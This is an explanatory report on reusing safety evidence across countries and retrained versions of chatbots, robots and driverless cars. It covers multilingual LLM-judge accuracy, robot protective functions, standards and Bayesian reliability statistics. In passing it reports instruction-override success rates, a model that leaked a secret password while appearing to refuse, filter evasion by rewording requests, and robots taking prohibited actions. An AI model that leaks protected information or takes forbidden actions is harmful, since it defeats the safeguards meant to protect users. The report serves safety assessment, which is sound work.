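Automatic judges make large tests affordable, but their accuracy varies by language. In the joint exercise, the judge's verdicts differed from those of the human markers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, 8.9 per cent in Farsi, 8.3 per cent in French and 6.7 per cent in Korean. In the other four languages the figure was 5 per cent or less.

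Japan's institute published its counts in full for one set of 400 prompts, which shows how much the choice of marker can matter.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 16.8% | 37.5% |
| Refusals, according to people | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The judge missed 40 of Model 1's 81 unacceptable answers and 19 of Model 2's 30. It never rejected an answer that the human markers accepted. The markers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so independent markers might have disagreed with the judge more often.

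The judge erred most often when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret declined to reveal it but said that the password was not "Delta012". The judge marked this answer as safe even though it contained the password. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only at the start of an answer, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. Vij and colleagues suggest this is because a blunt refusal would seem impolite.

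Human markers also disagree. An English marker and a French marker read answers with similar content about disabling copyright protection, and only the French marker thought they were detailed enough to act on. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. A company that hires new markers in another country may therefore get a different score for the same answers.

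Newer judges can do better. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which agreed with two human markers on 93 to 97 per cent of 300 answers when the judge and the markers sorted them only into safe and unsafe. But native speakers helped with only three of the languages, and the markers relied on Google Translate for the rest.

A company can't choose an AI judge by its general ability in the language. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Tiny Aya came first on a Korean knowledge test and last as a judge of safety in Korean. The type of question also matters, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused but poorly on cultural sensitivity. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies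 that never compared their judge with people.

Marking is harder still for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's third exercise, which tested two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both judges were usually more lenient than the human markers, but they were stricter in Mandarin. An assessor therefore cannot correct a judge's scores by subtracting the same amount in every language.

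The agents' tools needed translating too. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. Even in English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out, and these failures could count as failed safety tests, so the pass rates reflect competence as well as safety.

### Safety by language

Averaged across languages, one model in the second exercise answered 85.1 per cent of prompts acceptably and the other 73.7 per cent, with human ratings taking precedence. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Some of the gaps behind these averages were larger. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other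 language for one model and 14 points for the other.

English was not reliably safer in later studies either. In the agent exercise, it was safer for one model but not for the other. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations failed most often in English. These included all 16 from the Grok family, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of requests in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. A company therefore can't estimate its model's safety in B's language by applying a standard reduction to the English score.

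*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports even less consistency across 12 South Asian languages. The safety verdicts on a prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. Agreement among so many languages is a demanding standard, though. If all 12 verdicts had to match, and each had an independent 15 per cent chance of differing from the usual one, only about 14 per cent of prompts would show full agreement.

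### The same pass mark on two tests

A regulator has to decide what score is good enough. A Chinese technical standard first issued in February 2024 requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 or more questions. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

Such a number means little unless readers know whether the judge or people marked the answers. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, Model 2 in the Japanese table would pass if the judge marked it and fail if people did. With a target for refusals, the judge could instead fail a model that people would pass, because it missed so many genuine refusals.

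The mix of questions matters just as much. In an example with invented numbers, two regional versions of the same chatbot, A and B, each score 95 per cent on their own country's test. Country A's test has 60 per cent direct requests for harmful help and 40 per cent disguised ones, while country B's has 90 per cent direct and 10 per cent disguised. The common set has equal numbers of each.

| | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Own test | Common set |
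|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 99% | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| Version B | 97% | 77% | 95% | 87% |

Version B does worse than version A on both kinds of request, but its test is easier. On the common set, B fails 13 per cent of the time and A fails 6 per cent. If B's judge also missed half of the unacceptable answers, as happened with Model 1 in Japan, the gap would be wider, and B's reported 95 per cent on its own test would correspond to a true score of 90.

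### A shared core of test items

Countries could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on a shared core of test questions and each adding local ones. The network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls for using the same criteria and graders in any comparison and checking automatic scores against human ones. However, it mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out refusal testing, on which most chatbot safety scores depend.

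Data localization would be less of an obstacle to sharing a core set of test prompts than to sharing road footage, because people can write the prompts without using anyone's data. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that arms export rules may restrict who can see questions about weapons.

The core only works if its items are about equally hard in every language. Zhang and colleagues estimate this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They model the probability of a safe answer as

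P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ is the adjustment for that model in a given language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that one prompt in that language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If α is 1, θ is 2 and everything else is 0, the model answers safely 88 per cent of the time. Raising τ to 1 lowers the same model's rate to 73 per cent.

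To estimate these terms, the researchers chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose results were most alike across languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. A core could consist of such anchors. Given one safe and one unsafe answer in a language left out of the fitting, the fitted model would give the safe one the higher probability of being safe about 87.5 per cent of the time. But if every anchor became harder in Telugu, the method would wrongly attribute the change to the language or to the AI models, because it has nothing else to compare the anchors with.

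Finding test items that are stable across languages may take a lot of screening. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models translated tests of maths and general knowledge. The difficulty rankings of the maths questions in different languages correlated at about 0.5 on average, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Even so, half of the maths questions, chosen by difficulty, ranked the models almost exactly as the full test did. If safety tests behave the same way, a core set of items could show which of two versions is safer more reliably than it could show how often each one fails.

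The core also has to be large enough to detect real differences between versions. In the invented example, a gap of 7 points on 400 common prompts is too large to attribute to chance. With 100 prompts, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, and the two versions could be equally safe. If the core stays in use for years, its prompts may leak into training data, in the original language or in translation, so the countries would need to keep it private and replace prompts regularly.

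A good result on such a core would let an authority in B rely on a comparison with the original model for harms that both countries define alike. It may also be some evidence about similar harms outside the core, since Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others. But they tested requests about things like theft and weapons, which developers commonly train models to refuse. A European developer has little reason to train its model to refuse to write an essay on Taiwan, so the model could do very well on the core and still fail China's political questions.

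## Robots and the protective functions that do not depend on the learned model

A chatbot's safety depends mostly on its weights, so a retrained version needs new tests. Engineers can make part of a robot's safety independent of the weights by using protective functions that industrial robots had long before they had learned controllers. A speed limit caps how fast the arm moves, and a force limit stops it from pressing too hard. Separation monitoring slows or stops the robot when a person comes near. Restricted zones keep the arm out of certain areas, and an emergency stop lets anyone halt the machine with a button.

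If these functions work whatever the model commands, a company can retrain the model in country B and keep the test results for them.

### From command to motor

Suppose a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf. The VLA is a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands. It outputs a command to move the gripper forward at half a metre per second, and ordinary software converts this into a speed for each joint.

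The command passes through a safety controller, a separate computer with its own sensors, before it reaches the motors. Position sensors in the joints show whether the arm is about to enter a restricted zone or break the speed limit. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. If everything is within limits, the motors carry out the command unchanged. Otherwise, the controller slows the arm, or cuts the power and applies the brakes.

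The smallest safe distance follows from simple arithmetic:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + m

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the system's reaction time, t_s the time the arm takes to stop, d_s the distance it travels while stopping, and m a margin for measurement error. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a stopping distance of 8 centimetres and a margin of 15 centimetres, S is 0.92 metres.

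This formula does not include the model's weights, so engineers can specify, build and test the function without them. To test it, they send the safety controller many kinds of commands, including ones that no well-trained model would produce, and check that the arm stops in time.

### What still changes with the weights

Retraining can still change how much harm the robot does. Let d be how often the model issues a dangerous command, p the chance that the protective function fails to stop one, and u the rate of harm that the function does not cover. The total rate of harm is then

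H = d × p + u

In a hypothetical example, the old model issues 10 dangerous commands per 1,000 hours, protection fails once in 10,000 times (p), and other harm occurs 0.02 times per 1,000 hours (u). The total rate of harm, H, is 0.021 per 1,000 hours. If retraining triples the dangerous commands and doubles the other harm, H rises to 0.043, and u accounts for 0.020 of the 0.022 increase. The old evidence for p is still correct, but it covers the smaller part of the risk.

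The value of p also has to hold for any command the new model might produce. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a robot controller designed to make this provable. A large model interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to a very small network. The small network also receives distances from a laser scanner and chooses the movement. A verification program searches for inputs, including any numbers the large model could supply, that would make the small network steer into an obstacle.

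In the version with a vision-language-action model (VLA), the program certified 91.2 per cent of the possible inputs as safe. For the rest, a conventional check replaces unsafe movements. The certificate is statistical, with a target error rate of at most 0.5 per cent among the certified inputs. It remains valid if a company retrains only the large model, because it covers every output that model could produce. But the small network is also learned, so a company that retrains both has to repeat the verification.

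On a real robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs with the protective check and a collision rate of 27.8 per cent without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs both with and without the check. No collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent.

Protective functions can make a robot less useful. In simulation, the check lowered the VLA version's success rate from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that improved collision avoidance for the whole arm in every case but hindered some tasks. Training can help a model cope with such interruptions, which is the aim of *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). After retraining, a company therefore has to test again how well the robot works with its protective functions, even if the evidence for the functions themselves is still valid.

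### When the old evidence no longer applies

Each protective function relies on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and moving the robot to another country can make those assumptions false even if the model's weights stay the same.

| Function | What it relies on | What can invalidate the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Joint positions | A longer tool, whose tip moves faster |
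| Force limit | Measured force or motor current | A sharp tool, or people more fragile than the limit assumes |
| Separation monitoring | Distance to the nearest person | Blind spots, or people who move faster than assumed |
| Restricted zones | The arm's position in a known room | A different layout |
| Emergency stop | A person who notices and can reach the button | A user who cannot reach it, or a gripper that drops its load when it loses power |

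The force limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, draw on tests with healthy adults, so a limit that suits factory workers may be too high for a toddler. The load also matters, because a heavier object lengthens the stopping distance, and a pan that has slipped from the gripper keeps moving after the arm stops. Tests of the protective functions hold only for the loads they included, and a retrained model may pick up different objects or grip them less firmly.

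Some protective functions also depend on recognising objects. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) acts only on the commanded movement and works with any VLA, but a learned recogniser first has to find the hazard. If the recogniser misses an object that is common only in B, the filter offers no protection from it. The filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) sets its limits from the geometry of the work area, so it does not depend on recognising objects, but it needs new settings in a factory with a different layout.

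The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) depends on the learned model. In less than a millisecond, it finds the object the robot is reaching for by reading the VLA model's attention, the internal signals that show which parts of the image most influence the model's output. Retraining can change those signals, so the filter needs new tests with every new set of weights.

### Harm that a force limit cannot prevent

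A robot can also do harm with slow, gentle movements, for example by putting medicine within a baby's reach. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction leads to harm. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. The team fine-tuned three VLAs on hazard-free demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of runs in the hazardous scenes that ended in harm.

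| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| π0 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| π0.5 | 19.0 | 34.6 |

Harm rose because fine-tuning made the models better at carrying out instructions, including dangerous ones. Before that, they had mostly lacked the skill to do damage. A company that trains a robot on local data to make it more useful should expect the same effect unless it also teaches the robot when not to act.

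Harm here means that the simulated objects reached a dangerous arrangement; no one measured injuries. A force limit might lessen the impact on the cat, but it would not help with medicine. Chang and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that steer the robot through motion commands, which caused harm in 61.1 per cent of the poisoning runs.

### Robots in new homes and workplaces

*HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation in which a robot works with smart-home devices, separately measures how moving the same model to new homes affects success and harm. Google's Gemma model attempted 174 combinations of home and task in ten further homes. Based on its results in the main house, it was expected to pass 105 of them (60.3 per cent), but it passed 73 (42.0 per cent).

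Gemma also took prohibited actions in 15 runs in the new homes, compared with none in the main run. In seven of the eight homes that included the task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Tests in the main house had not revealed this mistake, and no speed or force limit would have prevented it.

Robots that succeed at most of their tasks can still behave unsafely, even in a familiar setting. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks. Fifteen models completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks but broke a rule in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs included a violation. The rules are strict (pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres is a violation) and the scenes contain no people, so many of these violations would be rough handling rather than danger.

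The model GR00T-N1.7 had a success rate almost 25 points higher than OpenVLA's, but it was safe in only 72.0 per cent of runs, compared with 77.4 per cent for OpenVLA. A higher success rate after retraining is therefore no evidence that safety has held up. Retraining can also improve safety. When Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 further on runs labelled safe or unsafe, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent. There was a similar gap between success and safety in other simulated tests. In *SafeStage* (2026), 23.9 per cent of all runs completed the task while breaking a safety requirement, and *OopsieVerse* (2026) reports that GR00T often caused damage while succeeding.

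The largest of these studies on real robots, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured only success and partial progress. It tested robots at 124 sites, in a network that includes campuses in Singapore, homes in Malaysia and factories in China. Without fine-tuning for the task, no system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any of six task categories. When a fine-tuned robot risked damaging something, the operators could stop the run and count it as a failure, so the scores do not separate dangerous runs from other failures.

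Fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, greatly improved some models. π0.5 reached an average success rate of 93.6 per cent on a two-armed robot. On the same robot, the operators ended the tests of two other fine-tuned models early for safety reasons, one of them after a single attempt at a drawer task. On one type of arm, π0.5 ranked last of five VLAs before fine-tuning and first afterwards, although the tasks and starting weights also differed. A company that chooses its base model by its performance before local training may therefore choose the wrong one.

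There is much less evidence on robots whose training data must stay in one country. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla China Deploys Local AI Data Center, Urgently Hires AI Scientists* reports that Tesla is hiring people in Shanghai to train AI for its humanoid robot Optimus. This suggests that local robot training is coming, but job advertisements contain no safety results. Nguyen and colleagues gave every fine-tuned model the same demonstrations and compared results by robot and task rather than by country, so their study doesn't show how much safety a robot loses when its developer cannot pool recordings across borders.

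### Standards for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and ISO (2025) published its current edition on 5 February 2025. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace, including safeguards and the risk assessment. Evidence under Part 1 can carry over when the robot moves to another country, but much of the work under Part 2 must be redone for a different workplace, even if the model's weights stay the same.

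The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new edition also includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. It covers industrial settings, so a company cannot rely on it alone for a robot that works in people's homes.

Engineers usually rate a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For performance level d, which robots are commonly required to meet, that probability must be below one in a million. The rating suits scanners, relays and brakes, whose parts fail at known rates, but is less suitable for a learned person detector, which can miss someone even when all its hardware is working.

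### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must use the old directive until then and can't choose between the two at any point, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV).

The EU's machinery regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A learned detector that triggers a robot's stop could fall into this category, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model that only decides how to move a cup normally would not if separate functions protect people. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep machine learning out of their protective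 functions.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector whose weights are fixed once it is on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. This is not an official interpretation, and testing companies earn money from assessments, but a cautious manufacturer would plan for it. According to the farm-machinery trade body CEMA, the manufacturer's risk assessment for a self-evolving machine must also consider how the machine will behave after it goes on sale.

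In July 2026, another EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

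Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection in the meantime. Their example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. However, the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products also start only in August 2028, and EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, points out that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. The unions' concern that the new requirements could be weaker than the old ones is harder to answer, because the Commission still has to settle the details.

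### The same design in cars and chatbots

Carmakers can add an independent collision-avoidance layer that measures the distance to an obstacle and brakes regardless of what the driving model has planned. As with a robot, the layer's test results can remain valid after retraining because it does not depend on the learned model. But a slow robot arm stops within centimetres and is usually safe when still, whereas a car at 100 kilometres an hour needs roughly 50 metres to brake, and stopping on a motorway creates a new danger. The layer also has to distinguish a real obstacle from a bridge or a metal plate in the road, so it needs new tests where roads look different.

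For a chatbot, the equivalent is a separate filter on its answers. The developer can leave the filter unchanged while retraining the chatbot, but the guarantee is weaker because the filter has to judge what an answer means instead of measuring a distance or a force. The filter is usually a learned model too, so its accuracy can vary by language, as the AI judges' accuracy did. Users can also reword a request until a harmful answer gets through, but rewording an instruction to a robot does not change the distance between its arm and a person's hand. A company that retrains its chatbot in Korean therefore has to test even an unchanged filter on the new Korean answers.

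## Calculating how much earlier evidence counts for a new version

A company that must retest its model in country B would like to use its results from country A to reduce the new testing. How much less testing those results justify depends on whether the place, the model, or both have changed.

### Testing without the old results

Suppose a company draws test scenarios at random from B's operating conditions, and the model fails each one with the same unknown probability, independently of the rest. If that probability were p, the chance of n scenarios in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. For a worse model the chance would be smaller still. After n failure-free scenarios, the confidence that the failure probability is below p is therefore

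confidence = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995. For 99 per cent confidence, it is about 4,603. If the model fails once, the company needs about 4,740 scenarios for 95 per cent confidence.

The number is inversely proportional to p. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) uses a rate of one death per 100 million miles for American drivers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does better, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Repeating that in every country with its own regional version would be impractical, so the earlier driving record is very useful if it counts at all towards the safety case for a new version.

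### Reweighting old results for a new region

If the model's weights stay the same and only the place changes, a company can adjust its old results for how often each situation occurs in B. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) explains the principle with an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7 per cent. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match the German mix.

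For a driving model, the calculation is

R_B(f_A) = b₁q₁ + b₂q₂ + … + b_kq_k

where b_i is the share of situation i among B's scenarios and q_i is the old model's failure rate in that situation. This amounts to giving each old result a weight of w = b_i / a_i, where a_i is the situation's share of the old tests.

Suppose that wet-night scenes made up 2 per cent of 10,000 old trials but make up 20 per cent of the conditions in B. Each of the 200 wet-night results gets a weight of 10, and each of the other 9,800 gets 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Because a few results now carry much of the weight, the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

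(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 10,000² / 26,531 ≈ 3,770

The figure of 3,770 applies to estimating the average failure rate when failures are about equally likely in every situation. A safety claim also has to allow for failures being concentrated on wet nights. Even if none of the 200 wet-night trials failed, the failure rate on wet nights could still be as high as 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would add 0.3 percentage points to B's overall rate. About 1,000 random trials in B without a failure would give the same assurance, so the 10,000 old trials are worth only about 1,000 new ones for ruling out a high failure rate.

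Reweighting fails for a situation that never occurred in A, because a_i is zero and there is no result to weight. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a cautious estimate that also covers untested situations. If the software has handled a situation t times without failure, its expected failure probability there is 1/(2 + t), which is one half when t is zero. If 5 per cent of B's scenarios involve dense scooter traffic that never occurred in A, those scenarios add 0.025 to the expected failure rate. After 198 failure-free tests in such traffic, they would add 0.00025.

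The method also assumes that a situation is equally difficult in both places. A "wet night" in B may involve unfamiliar road markings, and no weighting of Boston's scenes would have shown how a Boston model handles left-hand traffic in Singapore. Wiesbrock recommends subdividing situations until the failure rate is about the same throughout each, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically.

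Retraining is a more basic obstacle because it changes the model's weights, and the failure rates q_i are those of the old model. Reweighting can therefore estimate the environment effect but not the retraining effect. In the invented example at the start, it correctly predicts the old model's 2.8 failures per 100,000 scenarios in B, but it cannot predict the retrained model's 2.0.

### How closely a test suite matches real conditions

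Before reweighting, an assessor may want to know how far the old tests differ from B's conditions. A common measure is the total variation distance. It adds up the differences between the two shares of every situation and halves the sum:

D = ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_k − b_k|)

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. In the wet-night example it is ½ × (0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses logarithms to compare each mix with the average of the two. Here it is about 0.05, out of a maximum of 0.69.

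Both measures need the true shares in B, which nobody knows exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates them by combining observations with an initial guess, and varies how heavily the guess counts, which produces a range instead of a single number. Its example has 1,600 test scenarios in 32 categories, one for each combination of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. The distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which the paper describes as a very close match.

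That closeness seems to come from how the example was built. The team had deliberately overrepresented bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic in the suite, which should have produced a visible gap. But the distance grows with the weight given to the initial guess exactly as it would if the 1,600 test scenarios had also been used as the observations of real traffic. If they were, the calculation mostly compares the suite with itself. A company preparing for B needs observations from B, although it can base the initial guess on public weather records and traffic surveys without exporting footage.

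The suite can also have a serious gap even when the distance is small. At a distance of 0.0045, one scenario in 220 could be of a kind that the suite lacks. If the model always failed in those scenarios, its failure rate would be more than four times a target of 0.001.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When a model's weights have changed, assessors need a different approach. They can use the old record to form an initial belief about the new model, then revise it with new tests. In Bayesian inference, this initial belief is called the prior, and it spreads probability over all possible failure rates. Each test result shifts probability towards the rates under which that result was more likely. A whole prior is hard to justify because an assessor rarely has grounds to say exactly how probable every failure rate is.

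Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The method applies the test results to every prior compatible with those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion.

For example, suppose that a review of the development process makes an assessor 80 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. The company has to show that it is at most 0.001. The least favourable prior puts 80 per cent of the probability at exactly 0.0001 and the remaining 20 per cent just above 0.001. A much worse model would soon fail a test and give itself away, whereas one that is barely unacceptable can pass for a long time. After n failure-free tests, the confidence is

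0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

Confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 1,730 tests with the 80 per cent prior belief, compared with 2,995 without it. How far the lower number can be trusted depends on how well founded that prior belief is.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that a prior allowing only two exact failure rates is a cautious reading of the evidence, and that the assessor's actual beliefs are the constraints the prior must satisfy. No real assessor believes that only those two rates are possible. Salako and Muhammad also note that the worst prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another.

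### A new system in the same place

Regulators often accept a new product if it is no worse than an existing one. American rules require some medical devices to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires changes to keep safety "at least equivalent". In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out what such a claim implies when the assessor's confidence in it, c, is less than 100 per cent.

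Let p_A be the old system's failure probability, which the assessor knows exactly, and p_B the new system's, which nobody knows. The expected value of p_B is an average over two cases:

E[p_B] = c × E[p_B, if p_B ≤ p_A] + (1 − c) × E[p_B, if p_B > p_A]

If the new system is no worse, its failure probability is at most p_A. If it is worse, nothing limits how much worse, so the probability could be as high as 1. Therefore

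E[p_B] ≤ c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

With p_A = 0.0001 and c = 0.9, the bound is about 0.10, a thousand times the old system's failure probability. Nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent doubt, so a better record for the old system would hardly lower the bound.

Passing new tests quickly reduces such an extreme figure, because a system that fails every time would not pass any. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the bound for an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the old failure probability is at most 0.001. The columns show different levels of confidence that the new system is no worse.

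| Failure-free tests of the new system | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the stated beliefs allow the old system to be exactly that bad and the new one to be just as bad. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may be much better than 0.001. For conventional software, this can be a belief that the program contains no faults, but that is hard to defend for a neural network, which Wiesbrock expects to always make some mistakes.

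Littlewood and colleagues show that using what is known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability is uncertain and averages 0.001. Using that distribution as the new system's prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.000009 after 100,000 failure-free tests. The worst case consistent with the new system being no worse is 0.000026, almost three times as high.

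An improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. If the old system is terrible, a copy of it would fail early in testing. A new system that is better, but still not good, would pass many more tests. A prior copied from the old system gives too little probability to this middle range, so passing the tests looks more reassuring than it is.

### The same system in a new place

Littlewood and colleagues note that their results have a counterpart for the case where the same system moves to a new environment believed to be no harsher than the old one. They mention the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance platform, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, where that belief proved wrong. The first Ariane 5 was destroyed in flight in 1996.

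Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed this case for driverless cars in August 2026. Their example is a car that has driven in a city in winter (A) and will now drive there in summer (B). X_A and X_B are its unknown failure probabilities per scenario. The assessor states three beliefs:

- P(X_A ≤ ε) = θ
- P(X_B ≤ ε) = θ
- P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ

Here the engineering goal ε is 0.0001, and the assessor is 80 per cent confident (θ) that the car meets it in each season. The no-worse-than confidence φ, which corresponds to Littlewood's c, is 90 per cent. The company wants to show that X_B is at most 0.001.

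The evidence is n_A scenarios in winter and n_B in summer, all without failure. If the failure probabilities are X_A and X_B, the chance of this record is (1 − X_A)^n_A × (1 − X_B)^n_B. The optimisation covers all joint priors for X_A and X_B that satisfy the three beliefs, updates each on this record and finds the lowest confidence that X_B ≤ 0.001.

Adding 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 summer ones raises the published confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent. The team calculates that 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones.

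The benefit levels off as the old record grows. A prior that satisfies all three beliefs and spreads the probability over four points shows why. For each point, the last column gives the chance of no failures in 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios.

| Prior probability | X_A | X_B | Chance of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.887 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just over 0.001 | 0.819 |
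| 0.1 | just over 0.001 | just over 0.001 | 0.301 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The winter record makes it less likely that the car is bad in both seasons (the third row). It doesn't make it less likely that the car is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer (the second row), because such a car would also have a perfect winter record. Once the third row is negligible, more winter driving can't rule out anything else.

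Multiplying the first column by the last gives a confidence of 0.621 / (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030), or 84.7 per cent. This contradicts the published 89.9 per cent, because the worst-case confidence over all permitted priors cannot be higher than the confidence for any one of them. Salako and colleagues derived formulas for the same three beliefs in 2021, and this prior is the worst case under those formulas. The August paper omits its proof, so it may rely on a further, unstated restriction. Old scenarios count for a similar amount either way, since under the 2021 formula 1,000 of them count as much as about 160 new ones.

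According to that formula, the benefit of more winter scenarios levels off and then reverses. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence peaks at 85.8 per cent with about 2,200 winter scenarios. With 10,000 winter scenarios, it falls to 75.5 per cent, below the 82.7 per cent that the summer scenarios alone would justify. A car with a failure probability of 0.0001 has a fair chance of failing at least once in 10,000 scenarios, so a flawless record of that length starts to favour the second row over the first.

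Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which excellent performance in A suggests poor performance in B. But the three beliefs don't exclude such a prior, so the assessor needs evidence that does. The team also tried a stronger belief, that B is equally likely to be no worse than A however well or badly A performs. The same record then justified more confidence, but very long records still eventually reduced it.

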